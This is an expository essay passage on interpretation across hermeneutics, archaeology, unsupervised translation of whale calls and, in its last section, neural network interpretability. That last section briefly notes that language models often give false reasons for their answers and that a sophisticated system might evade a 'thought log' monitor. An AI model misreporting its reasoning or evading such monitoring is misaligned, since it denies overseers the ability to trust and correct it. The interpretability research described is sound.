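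Mantzavinos has also suggested that the hermeneutic circle describes a psychological process. People usually understand sentences automatically and search consciously for an interpretation only when something goes wrong, as with "The old man the boats". Most readers first take *man* as a noun, then have to go back and read it as a verb. Psychologists can study this search experimentally. Their results would explain how readers arrive at an interpretation, but a historian would still need evidence that the interpretation was correct.

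### Does the interpreter's standpoint matter?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that the only grounds an interpreter can offer for a reading are other readings. A political scientist who counts raised hands as votes is already interpreting, because raising a hand is a vote only among people who have the practice of voting. Taylor also contrasted Western negotiation, in which separate parties bargain for their own interests, with traditional Japanese villages that made decisions by consensus. Recording the villagers as "negotiating" would therefore misdescribe them.

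Taylor was right that social facts are seldom free of interpretation, but some readings are less open to doubt than others. A clerk who recorded how many hands went up may have had no opinion about the historian's theory, so his reading can be evidence against it. Taylor accepted that some disagreements would remain because one side lacked the necessary insight and might have to change themselves to gain it. This may sometimes be true, but it is a dangerous rule for settling disputes, because any interpreter can use it to dismiss a critic.

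A second circle comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that people bring presuppositions to whatever they interpret. Inwood asks whether this makes every interpretation arbitrary, or at least endlessly revisable. Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer thought it did not. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that readers need their "prejudices" (judgements formed in advance) to understand anything, but that a reader who is open to a text can discover that some of them are mistaken. He described successful understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's outlook and that of the past both contribute.

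Bisschop (2021), in *The Epistemology of Textual Interpretation*, objects that Gadamer treated applying a text as part of interpreting it. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, Bisschop argues, working out what the sign means is a different task from deciding whether the ban covers roller skates. The example only partly supports him, since a judge who rules on roller skates may also be settling what "vehicle" means in that law. But nobody has to apply an order that a dead king gave his troops, so historians can ask what he meant by it without deciding what it should mean today.

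Gadamer's claim that no one interprets from a neutral standpoint is hard to dispute, but it does not show that any particular bias can't be corrected. For example, anyone could test Evans's idea about the double-axe sign in Linear B by counting where it occurred.

### What the author meant, and what the author was doing

The American critic E. D. Hirsch wanted a standard for interpretation that did not change with the reader. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) he distinguished a text's meaning, which is what the author meant by the words, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to someone or something else. He gave the example of the English poet Matthew Arnold, who publicly attacked his own poem *Empedocles on Etna*. Hirsch argued that if the poem's meaning had changed with Arnold's opinions, Arnold would have had nothing to repudiate.

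Hirsch thought critics could seldom be certain of an author's meaning but could rank readings by probability. His best-known example is a short poem by Wordsworth about a dead girl, who no longer moves or sees and turns with the earth "With rocks, and stones, and trees." Cleanth Brooks read this ending as expressing horror that she had become a lifeless thing. F. W. Bateson read it as consolation, because she had joined the life of nature. Both readings make sense of the whole poem, so critics cannot choose between them on coherence alone. Hirsch judged Bateson's more probable because when Wordsworth wrote the poem, he regarded rocks and trees as part of a living whole.

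This reasoning is sensible, but the probability depends on which other poems the critic uses for comparison. Wordsworth's poems about nature support Bateson's reading. Another of his poems about a dead girl, from the same period, ends with her in her grave and the words "The difference to me!", which supports Brooks's. A critic using Hirsch's method has to justify the choice of comparison, ideally before seeing which reading it supports.

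In 1946, W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that the author's intention was neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeded. This claim concerns the work's quality. A poet can fail to write a good poem and still have meant something by it, so historians can accept the claim and still ask what an author intended.

The British historian Quentin Skinner (1969) studied what authors were doing when they wrote. He worked out everything someone could have been communicating with those words at that time, then used the surrounding writings to identify which one the author intended. In one of his examples, a Renaissance writer advises princes to learn how not to be virtuous. The writer was repeating a commonplace if many others were giving this advice, but attacking accepted morality if hardly anyone had dared to say it in print. The sentence means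 the same in both cases, but the action is different, as with the twitch and the wink.

Skinner's method also rules out some readings. Historians had credited Marsilius of Padua, who died in the 1340s, with contributing to the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner objected that Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate that began centuries later.

Conventions are a less reliable guide to intention when an author parodies them. In 1702 Daniel Defoe anonymously published a pamphlet that urged the government to crush the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. He was a Dissenter himself and was parodying their enemies, but many readers took him seriously, and he ended up in the pillory. A historian who knew only the conventions of such pamphlets would make the same mistake. Defoe's religion and his later explanations, both outside the text, are the best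 evidence of parody. That evidence is not conclusive by itself, because Defoe faced punishment and so had a motive to say he was joking.

### The strange passenger

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1979 that interpreters already use the hypothetico-deductive method, which people usually associate with the natural sciences:

1. The interpreter proposes a hypothesis about the text or action.
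2. The next step is to deduce, with the help of other assumptions, what else should be true if the hypothesis is right.
3. The interpreter then compares these consequences with the text and with other evidence.

If a consequence is false, the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is wrong. A true consequence supports the hypothesis but does not prove it, because a different hypothesis may have the same consequence.

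Føllesdal's example comes from the fifth act of Henrik Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*. Peer is sailing home to Norway in a storm when a passenger he has not noticed before appears beside him, talks to him strangely and disappears. After the ship sinks, the passenger reappears in the water while Peer clings to an upturned boat. Lagger's *Operiert die Hermeneutik des 19. Jahrhunderts tatsächlich hypothetisch-deduktiv?* lists the five readings Føllesdal considered: the passenger is fear, death, Ibsen himself, the Devil or Lord Byron.

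Martin Svenden defended the third reading in 1922. Ring, in *Ist hypothetisch-deduktive Methodik für geisteswissenschaftliches Interpretieren anwendbar?*, sets out his clues one by one. They all need an assumption that Svenden did not state, namely that a character who represents a real person shares that person's typical features. Some of the clues are much better than others:

| The passenger | Ibsen | Value as evidence |
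|---|---|---|
| Is white as a sheet and stays indoors by day | Was very pale and stayed indoors while writing the play | Fairly specific, but would also suit death |
| Wants to dissect Peer's corpse | Sometimes used words like "anatomy" | Poor, because using a word is not wanting to dissect someone |
| Remarks that time brings many changes | Had changed his views | Almost none, because this is true of most people |
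| Assures Peer that no one dies in the middle of the fifth act | Wrote the play | Good only if no one but an author can foretell a character's future |
| Seems to Peer a dreary moralist | Had the same reputation in Rome | Fairly specific |

The remark about the fifth act seems the most striking clue, but Føllesdal knew of other works in which characters who do not represent the author say such things. He preferred a few specific matches to many vague ones. A rough calculation shows why. If the passenger has 30 features, and a critic with a thick biography could find a loose match for each of them 30% of the time, the critic would expect nine matches for a person Ibsen never had in mind, which is about as many as Svenden had. A useful control would be to look for matches with several other well-documented writers under equally generous rules.

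In 1867 a reviewer took the passenger to represent dread, and Ibsen wrote to his fellow writer Bjørnstjerne Bjørnson that this had never occurred to him and that he had put the scene in as a caprice. His letter is strong evidence that he did not intend the passenger to represent dread, but weaker evidence that he intended nothing in particular, because the bad review had made him angry and he liked to leave interpreters guessing. Føllesdal would not have treated the letter as decisive, since he thought that a work's meaning depended on how its audience understood it. He also allowed that several readings might be equally plausible because an author wanted to suggest more than one.

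Føllesdal saw two differences between interpretation and natural science. First, a text offers limited data, while scientists can keep observing nature, so an interpreter often has to choose between rival interpretations by comparing how simple, complete and specific they are. He was too pessimistic about the supply of data, because new letters and drafts do turn up. Second, interpreters of human actions have to assume some rationality, for example that people's preferences are consistent and do not change without a reason. Føllesdal treated this assumption, like the principle of charity, as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn.

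### Objections to Føllesdal

Lagger rejects Føllesdal's claim that the classic German theorists of hermeneutics had been using this method all along. Wilhelm Dilthey, for instance, thought that understanding a work required an act of empathy with its author, which only a kindred spirit could perform. Such an interpreter offers no hypothesis for others to check. The objection is convincing as history, but it also supports Føllesdal's advice, because readers cannot check an act of empathy.

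Ring doubts that being able to rearrange a critic's arguments to fit the hypothetico-deductive method shows that the critic used it. Svenden may simply have looked for similarities. If unconscious reasoning also counts, perhaps all learning is hypothetico-deductive, which would make it trivial to claim that critics use the method.

A more technical objection is that if a hypothesis H predicts some evidence, so does "H and X", where X is any unrelated claim that does not contradict H. A clue that supports "the passenger is Ibsen" also supports "the passenger is Ibsen, and Ibsen hated herring". Oliver Scholz concluded that interpreters should accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos replies that nobody agrees on what makes an explanation the best, and relies on critical discussion to remove irrelevant claims. A simpler answer, using Bayes' rule, is that the clue raises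 the probability of the combined claim only because it raises the probability of H. The probability that Ibsen hated herring does not change.

Folde (2016), in *Interpretation and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method*, reviews other objections to Føllesdal's thesis, including that critics also use different kinds of argument and that some interpretations cannot be tested even in principle. He finds none of them fatal, but thinks that answering them all reduces the thesis to a modest one: the method is one way to justify empirical claims in interpretations that argue for a conclusion. This version is defensible, but it no longer shows that literary interpretation as a whole is scientific. That matters little for historians, because the claims they need to test, about what Defoe or Ibsen intended, are empirical.

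### Hawkes's ladder

Archaeologists often have to interpret behaviour without any words. In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked what they could infer in such cases, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. How people made things
2. How they got their food and other necessities
3. How they organised their society and politics
4. What they believed

The order makes sense because the lower steps depend more on physics and biology. Flint breaks the same way today as it did 10,000 years ago, so an archaeologist can copy an ancient axe and compare the waste flakes. But if someone buried the original under a doorway, no experiment can show whether it was an offering, a hidden valuable or rubbish, because different societies could have had different reasons for the same act.

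Hawkes's ladder is a good general guide, but new techniques can make a higher step easier to reach. In 2022 Chris Fowler and colleagues published DNA from 35 people buried in a tomb at Hazleton North in England about 5,700 years ago. Twenty-seven belonged to one family over five generations, descended from one man and four women. That is firmer evidence about a society than archaeologists have about many ancient tools. But as Hawkes would have recognised, DNA shows who descended from whom, not why people were buried together, which depended on what the community thought a family was.

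### Living societies as a guide

Archaeologists often interpret remains by looking for living or recorded societies that left similar ones. In 1967 the American archaeologist Lewis Binford discussed small pits packed with charred corncobs at a site in Illinois. Written accounts described several Native American peoples smoking hides over pits of this kind, so he proposed that the ancient pits had the same use. Two years later Patrick Munson pointed out that some peoples had used similar smoky fires to blacken pottery. Both analogies fitted the pits, so an archaeologist would need evidence that favors one over the other, such as blackened pots or hide-working tools nearby.

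The philosopher Alison Wylie defended analogy in 1985 against archaeologists who considered it hopelessly speculative. She argued that an analogy is weak if it rests only on a list of similarities, and stronger if there is a reason why the similar features go together. Corncobs in a small pit with little air burn slowly and produce a lot of smoke. This is a physical reason to connect such pits with smoking something, but it doesn't help us decide whether that was hides or pots.

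Wylie also explained how archaeologists can test claims about the past even though they need theories to interpret every find. She required that the theory used to interpret a find be independent of the hypothesis under test, and that different lines of evidence depend on different theories. She argued that when these theories come from unrelated fields, a find can contradict what the archaeologist already believes. Critics of archaeology had tended to assume that this could not happen if all evidence depends on theory.

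One of her examples was Christine Hastorf's research on households in the Mantaro Valley of Peru before and after the Inka conquest. Hastorf mapped plant remains in the houses and found that work with maize became more concentrated in certain areas after the conquest. She also used carbon isotope ratios in human bones, which reflect how much maize people consumed. Men and women had similar ratios before the conquest, but afterwards many of the men had consumed more maize than the women. Hastorf concluded that women were spending more time preparing maize, probably for beer, while men drank it at feasts and work parties organised by the Inka state.

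Hastorf relied on later descriptions of Andean households to connect the plant remains with women, and these descriptions might not apply to earlier centuries. The bone chemistry does not depend on them and could have shown no difference between the sexes, so its agreement with the plant remains is stronger evidence than agreement between two studies of plant remains would be. The bones show that men's and women's diets had diverged, but the feasts are inferred from historical accounts of how the Inka rewarded labour. An archaeologist has to check what each part of an argument depends on, much as a historian has to check whether witnesses share a source.

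### Millie's Camp

Archaeologists can occasionally check an interpretation by asking someone who was there. In *Millie's Camp* (1973), Robson Bonnichsen described a recently abandoned Indigenous camp in the Rocky Mountains of Alberta. He recorded the remains and inferred what people had done there, then compared his interpretation with the account of Millie, a former occupant, which he had not used to form it.

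Bonnichsen had made four kinds of mistake. Each has a tempting assumption behind it, which the invented examples in the last column illustrate.

| Mistake | Tempting assumption | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an object the wrong use | People use things for their usual purpose | A cooking pot that children used as a drum |
| Linking unrelated objects | Things that lie together belonged together | A knife and a bottle lost a month apart |
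| Misreading what people did in an area | Debris stays where people worked | Bones that dogs carried away from the kitchen |
| Misreading how areas were related | People used all the areas at the same time | Two hearths that one family used in turn, taken for the hearths of two families |

If the archaeologist links the wrong objects, they may infer an activity that never took place, and then interpret the whole camp in light of it. This is the vicious form of the hermeneutic circle. It is harder to notice here than in the letter about the bishop, because the archaeologist may not realise that they guessed the link between two objects.

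One camp cannot show how often archaeologists are wrong. Bonnichsen knew what manufactured goods were normally for, which someone excavating a prehistoric camp would not. Millie, as a former occupant, could have forgotten things or described what people usually did instead of what happened on a particular day. She was still a much better source than the remains on what an object was for or why someone had put it somewhere.

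Binford later found another reason why remains can mislead. In the 1970s he observed Nunamiut hunters at a caribou lookout in Alaska. The men ate, talked, played cards and carved things to pass the time. Watching for caribou left almost nothing on the ground, and much of the debris came from the carving and the meals. Someone who had only the debris might reasonably have concluded that the men went there to carve.

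## Can a communication system be translated from recordings alone?

Biologists have recorded thousands of sperm whale calls, but they have no equivalent of Millie to tell them what the calls meant, no bilingual text, and no related language that anyone understands. Some computer scientists think software might translate the calls anyway, because programs have learned to translate between human languages without a dictionary or any translated sentences.

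### Matching two maps of words

These programs first turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word's position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They calculate the positions from a large corpus and place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "cat" ends up near "dog" and far from "parliament". If words for the same things have similar neighbours in two languages, the two sets of positions will have roughly the same shape, although one may be rotated relative to the other.

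Shape alone can be enough to identify words. In an invented example, an unknown language has three words, A, B and C, and each pair has a number for how similar the two words are.

| English pair | Similarity | Unknown pair | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | 0.8 | A, C | 0.8 |
| queen, bread | 0.2 | A, B | 0.2 |
| king, bread | 0.1 | B, C | 0.1 |

A is "queen" because it belongs to the pairs with 0.8 and 0.2. B is then "bread" and C is "king". But if kings and queens were equally similar to bread, the program could swap the two words and the maps would match just as well.

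Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, applied this idea to maps of 200,000 words per language, made from Wikipedia:

1. The program rotates the English map, while a neural network tries to tell rotated English words from, say, Spanish ones. The program adjusts the rotation to make this as hard as possible.
2. It then picks out pairs of common words that are each other's nearest neighbours, and treats them as a provisional dictionary.
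3. It calculates the rotation that brings these pairs closest together.
4. To translate any other English word, it looks for the nearest Spanish one, with a correction for words that are close to too many others.

The program found a correct Spanish translation for 81.7% of 1,500 test words, slightly more than a similar program that started with a 5,000-word dictionary. The figures were 44% for Russian and 32.5% for Chinese, where the dictionary helped more.

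### Where the match fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method on other languages. They also tested a version that started from words spelled the same in both languages, such as many names.

| From English to | Correct with no starting words | Correct with shared spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
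| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

A Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not help. The method worked for about 30% of words between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related. Shared spellings serve as anchors, and even these crude anchors made the method work where shape alone had failed.

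Subject matter was just as important. When the English texts came from one source, such as parliamentary debates, and the Spanish texts from another, such as medical documents, accuracy fell almost to zero. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) reports a similar drop for whole sentences after training on United Nations documents in one language and web pages in the other.

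Better methods helped with some distant languages. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, reached between 14% and 56% for Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. But in every experiment in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020), systems trained on a modest 50,000 translated sentences beat the best system trained without any. Today's language models translate far better than these programs, but they were almost certainly trained on dictionaries and translated texts, which do not exist for whales.

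In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Levy, Paradise and colleagues tried to translate a code that contained no human words. One AI agent saw a photograph and sent six symbols to another, which had to pick out the same photograph from ten. The researchers then trained a translator on the messages and on English captions, without telling it which caption went with which message. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human captions, the best group of translations scored 9.2, compared with 0.07 for random messages. The translator usually got the main objects right but missed details. The messages and captions were about the same kind of photographs, an advantage that no one has with whales.

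### The mermaid's translation

Project CETI, a non-profit organisation that studies sperm whales, has supported theoretical work on whether such a translation is possible. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) defines a correct translation as the one that a mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' system would give. If English had no words for a message about the whales' sonar, she might say "(something about echolocation)". This definition sets Quine's problem aside by assuming that a right translation exists.

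Without a dictionary, the theory relies on a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible English translation before anyone looks at the recordings. A language model can supply these probabilities. GPT-3, for example, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as probable as the same sentence with "father". The program chooses from a fixed set of possible translators the one whose translations of all the recordings are jointly most probable.

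A false translator should eventually produce text that is recognizably incoherent or improbable. Suppose a whale mentions a reef and then says it saw many turtles there. If the translator changes only the first "reef" to "ocean basin", the text becomes incoherent. If it makes the change throughout, the text describes turtles living in the deep ocean, which is improbable and to which GPT-3 also assigned a low probability.

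The first of the paper's two mathematical models treats a language as a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. The English sentences in its example are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny crustaceans). The Welsh ones are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* occurs in every sentence, so it means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, so it means "shark", which makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring". For random networks of this kind, Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most:

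log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things in the English network, *r* the number in the animals' network, *d* the average number of links per thing, α the agreement between the networks (from 0 to 1) and *m* the number of recorded sentences. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first. Doubling the average number of links halves the first term, and doubling the agreement cuts it to a quarter. Complexity helps because each extra link is another chance to detect a wrong match.

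The second model assumes no grammar. Instead, a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense in both systems, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". The result follows from much the same reasoning as Shannon's for ciphers:

1. A translator that gets a fraction ε of messages wrong makes ε*m* mistakes in *m* different messages.
2. Each mistake has probability α of being nonsense, so the translator avoids nonsense altogether with a probability of about e^(−αε*m*).
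3. Out of *N* possible translators this bad, about *N*e^(−αε*m*) survive by luck.
4. This number falls to 1 when ε is ln *N* / (α*m*), so worse translators will probably not survive.

Suppose whales build messages from 100 units, and each unit could have any of 1,000 English meanings. The number of possible translations, *N*, is then 1,000^100, and ln *N* is about 691. If one mistranslation in ten produces nonsense, getting the error rate down to 10% takes about 69,000 different messages. By comparison, ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks* describes a 2024 study of 8,719 codas, the short series of clicks that whales exchange. Repeated messages don't count, because they rule out no further translations. An animal with 100 fixed calls, each a complete message, could therefore never supply enough evidence, however long biologists recorded it.

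### What the bounds assume

The theorems apply only if the correct translator is among those the program considers, and they do not account for how long the search would take. They also assume that someone has already divided the sounds into the right units. It is far from certain that this has been done for whales, because researchers have only recently described vowel-like differences between codas that do not show up in the timing of the clicks.

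The assumption that mistakes produce nonsense at random is more doubtful, because real mistakes can be systematic. If a translator always swaps two kinds of squid that live at the same depth and have the same predators, almost every sentence will still make sense. Pairs this similar are rare in random networks but common in the sea. Quine's example of translating a word as "rabbit stage" instead of "rabbit" is an extreme case, since it never produces nonsense.

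The prior is another weakness because it comes from human writing. A model trained on human writing may assign a low probability to what whales actually say. The program would then choose a false translation that sounds more like human writing. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge a related puzzle, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Shuffled conversations

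*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test of translators that needs neither a correct translation nor contact with the animals. The translator works on one animal's turn at a time, without seeing the others. A language model then compares the translated conversation in its true order with shuffled versions and chooses the more coherent one. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5. A program that invented each turn independently should do no better, because its turns would be no more coherent in the true order than in a shuffled one.

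A perfect translator can also fail the test. In one of the paper's imaginary examples, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive, she replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and it objects that it was fifty. The order matters there, but in another example cows repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", which makes as much sense in any order.

The experiments used human and invented languages rather than animal recordings. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles, ten in each of ten languages with little online text, such as Santali and Yakut. The researchers scored each translation against ten shuffled versions of itself and against the English article on the same subject, to see whether the two scores agreed. They then repeated the experiment, sentence by sentence, with ten alien languages that GPT-5 had invented, including Tuliq, whose speakers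 communicate through rock using neutrinos.

| Correlation between the shuffle score and the ordinary score | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average for each translating model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. The test therefore ranks translators well over many texts but is much less reliable for a single conversation.

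These results support the test, but under easier conditions than whales would present. The models received a detailed description of each invented language, at least 67,000 characters long, so they did not have to guess what its words meant. GPT-5 also wrote both the alien texts and their English versions, which probably follow an order that other language models rate as likely. The experiments mostly compared better and worse translators of languages about which something was known, which is a different problem from detecting a translator whose output is consistently false.

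Paradise and colleagues mention one way to cheat. If every segment began with a rising number, a translator that decoded only the numbers could get a perfect score, though anyone who read the translations would notice. Subtler clues could have the same effect. If whales called more quietly as a dive approached, a program could turn loud calls into greetings and quiet ones into farewells, and the order would look right.

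A consistently wrong story would be harder to detect. If a translator replaced "dive" with "walk" throughout the whales' conversation, the young whale would ask to go for a walk and its mother would say they had only just got back. The conversation would still make more sense in its true order than in most shuffled orders. The risk grows if researchers use the shuffle score to train the translator, as the paper suggests they might, because the score is no longer an independent test. A useful control would be to train a translator the same way on computer-generated clicks that have a regular order but no meaning, and see how high it scores.

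The paper also argues that recordings can be better value than experiments early on. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, a recording program with a quarter of the experimenter's budget should come within about 0.05 of the experimenter's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the calculation uses the same measure of loss for both, and if that measure does not distinguish a dive from a walk, more recordings will not help. According to the paper, experiments should be especially useful for fine distinctions and for situations that did not occur in the recordings.

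### Playing the calls back

In a playback experiment, researchers play a recorded call to animals and watch what they do. Decipherers have no way to intervene like this.

Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Observation alone cannot show that the calls tell listeners which predator is near, because the listeners may have seen it themselves. In a study published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler therefore played recorded calls from hidden loudspeakers when no predator was near. The monkeys ran into trees at leopard alarms, looked up at eagle alarms and looked down at snake alarms.

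The experiment showed that the calls were enough to produce the responses, but not what the calls meant. The first call could mean "leopard" or "run up a tree". Infant monkeys mistakenly gave eagle alarms to many kinds of bird and became more selective as they grew up, which suggests that they were learning which animals the call applied to.

Playback can also test a pattern that a computer has found. Michael Pardo and colleagues (2024) analysed 469 rumbles that wild African elephants addressed to particular companions. From the sound alone, their program identified the intended listener 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% in a control. This result could have been due to differences in the situations in which the elephants called. So the team played each of 17 elephants two calls from the same caller, one originally addressed to that elephant and one to another. The elephants were quicker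 to approach the loudspeaker and to answer when the call had been addressed to them. This is good evidence that the rumbles contain something like a name, although the team could not isolate the name within the call or establish that different callers used the same name for the same elephant.

A 2025 study of wild bonobos by Mélissa Berthet and colleagues did not use playback. For each of about 700 recordings, the researchers noted some 300 features of the context, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these features to map the calls, much as translation programs map words by their neighbours. They then compared combinations of calls with the individual calls in them, and found four combinations whose meanings seemed to come from their parts, including three in which one call appeared to modify the other. Because the map is based on observed contexts, it is a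 better basis for meaning than sound patterns alone. But the study shows when bonobos use a call, and listeners may respond to the situation as much as to the call.

Playback can disturb and harm animals. Paradise and colleagues cite research in which male sperm whales broke off dives when they heard killer whales, and song sparrows that heard predators for long periods produced 40% fewer young. Playback can also create the behaviour under study. Marmosets that heard friendly calls every day became friendlier to each other for a while. These are good reasons to do fewer experiments and to choose them carefully, using recordings to decide which calls are worth testing.

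### Is translation the right goal?

Some biologists doubt that animal signals contain messages to translate. Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan argued in 2009 that signals evolved to influence listeners, and that describing them in terms of "information" and "meaning" misleads researchers. A sudden loud call, for example, can startle a listener regardless of any message. This account explains some alarm calls well, but it explains less well why elephants respond differently to two similar rumbles from one caller.

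In 2023, Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi proposed that a machine has learned to talk to animals only if it uses the animals' own signals in several contexts and gets the response that another member of the species would get. By this standard, a fluent English transcript is not evidence of success. They also warned that even a machine that met these conditions could discuss only what the animals already communicate about.

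That seems too strict, since a transcript that correctly predicted what animals did next would be useful. But the critics are right that an English sentence can suggest far more than the evidence supports. Biologists can check every part of an entry that lists who gives a call, in what circumstances, and how listeners respond, even if it is less exciting than "Look out, a leopard!"

### Sperm whales in 2026

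In April 2026, Gašper Beguš and colleagues at Project CETI published an analysis of 3,948 codas from 15 whales in the eastern Caribbean. ScienceAlert reports that the codas fall into two types with different resonances, which the team compares to the vowels *a* and *i*. The *a* codas are longer, *i* codas have a short and a long form, and neighbouring codas influence each other. These features resemble human speech in how the sounds work. Quoted in a Gizmodo article reposted on SoylentNews, the team cautions that a change of tone can change the meaning of a Mandarin word, but nobody has established what any coda means. The theory of translation requires complex content, and complex sounds are only weak evidence of that, since birdsong and music have them too.

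*Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby* (Baisas, 2026) describes research in which scientists could predict from codas whether a ship was present. The whales might be commenting on the ship, but they might equally be adjusting their calls to its noise, as people do in a loud room. Playing engine noise with no ship nearby could help to separate these explanations. David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, also mentions models that predict dives from calls. This would be a promising starting point for interpreting the calls, though a call before a dive could be an invitation, an announcement or just a sign of excitement.

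Recordings suggest that sperm whales in the Mediterranean may be splitting into two groups with separate dialects (Simms, 2026, *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*). A program that pooled recordings from both groups could treat two versions of one call as different calls, so more data would not always make translation easier.

Beguš hopes that by 2031 his team will understand about 20 expressions, including verbs for diving and sleeping, and be able to use them with the whales. One test for "dive" would be to play the supposed verb to whales that have just surfaced, with a similar coda as a control, and see which makes them dive again.

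## Do these methods help in reading the internal states of neural networks?

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, whereas biologists who record a whale's calls cannot see what happens in its brain. But the researchers may still not know what any of those numbers stands for. Asking the network is unreliable. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites evidence that language models often give false reasons for their answers.

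### Numbers, features and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It changes these lists in a series of steps called layers, then uses the last list to predict the next token. The numbers it computes for a particular text are its activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, and it "fires" when the number is far from zero. The weights, which determine how strongly the units affect each other, stay the same for every text.

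A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, so it can find only what its makers look for. In a study that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. They could train the probes because they already knew where the pieces were.

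A sparse autoencoder can find things in a neural network that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of the first network's activations as a much longer list, almost all zeros, and to recover the original from it. The entries in the longer list are called features. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers applied this method to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers estimates that each original list had somewhat more than 10,000 numbers. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were nonzero at a time.

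Researchers usually name a feature by showing another language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Just under half of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, but Claude itself interpreted them, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable.

A label is a hypothesis about meaning, much like a proposed value for an unread sign. The interpretability researchers do not make this comparison or the later ones with Linear B, the Indus script and other historical cases, but Chalmers does make the link with radical interpretation.

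### From computation to belief

Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough. If the features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence doesn't show the system's attitude toward what it describes, and a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. He therefore wants to identify propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or half expecting something to be the case.

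His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Davidson's interpreter had to work from behaviour, and Lewis's from all the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers proposes a third version that starts from computational facts: a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers have nearly all the information that Chalmers's version requires about a neural network.

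They still need a theory of what makes an internal state be about one thing and not another. Chalmers describes two principles that most such theories use:

- **Information.** A state represents cats if it normally occurs when cats are present.
- **Use.** A state represents cats if it makes the system do things that concern cats, such as talk about them.

He reports a widespread belief that neither information nor use is enough to determine meaning. Information works for perception but not for abstract ideas like democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

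The Othello study used both a probe and an intervention. The probe's success shows only that the activations contain information about the board, which the network might not use. So the researchers changed the activations for one square from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one. The network's moves were then consistent with a white piece there. This is much better evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's success alone. Decipherers can't run a similar test on a scribe.

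A second example shows how an intervention can be misread as changing a model's belief. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) located activations that mattered when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edited the weights so that it answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the edit had changed something narrower than what people normally mean by a belief, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

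Chalmers names several obstacles to a thought log. There is no complete theory of how computational facts determine attitudes. To train a probe for truth, researchers need to know which statements are true, which is much harder for most subjects than for a board game. Each probe usually covers one proposition, and nobody can list in advance everything a system might think. Sparse autoencoders handle this last problem better, but they mostly find concepts, which researchers would still have to combine into propositions. Work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) takes a first step by detecting which names and countries a model has linked, such as that Greg lives in Italy. None of these methods yet identifies goals in general. The content of a state may also depend on the world outside the network, and a sophisticated system might find ways to evade the log.

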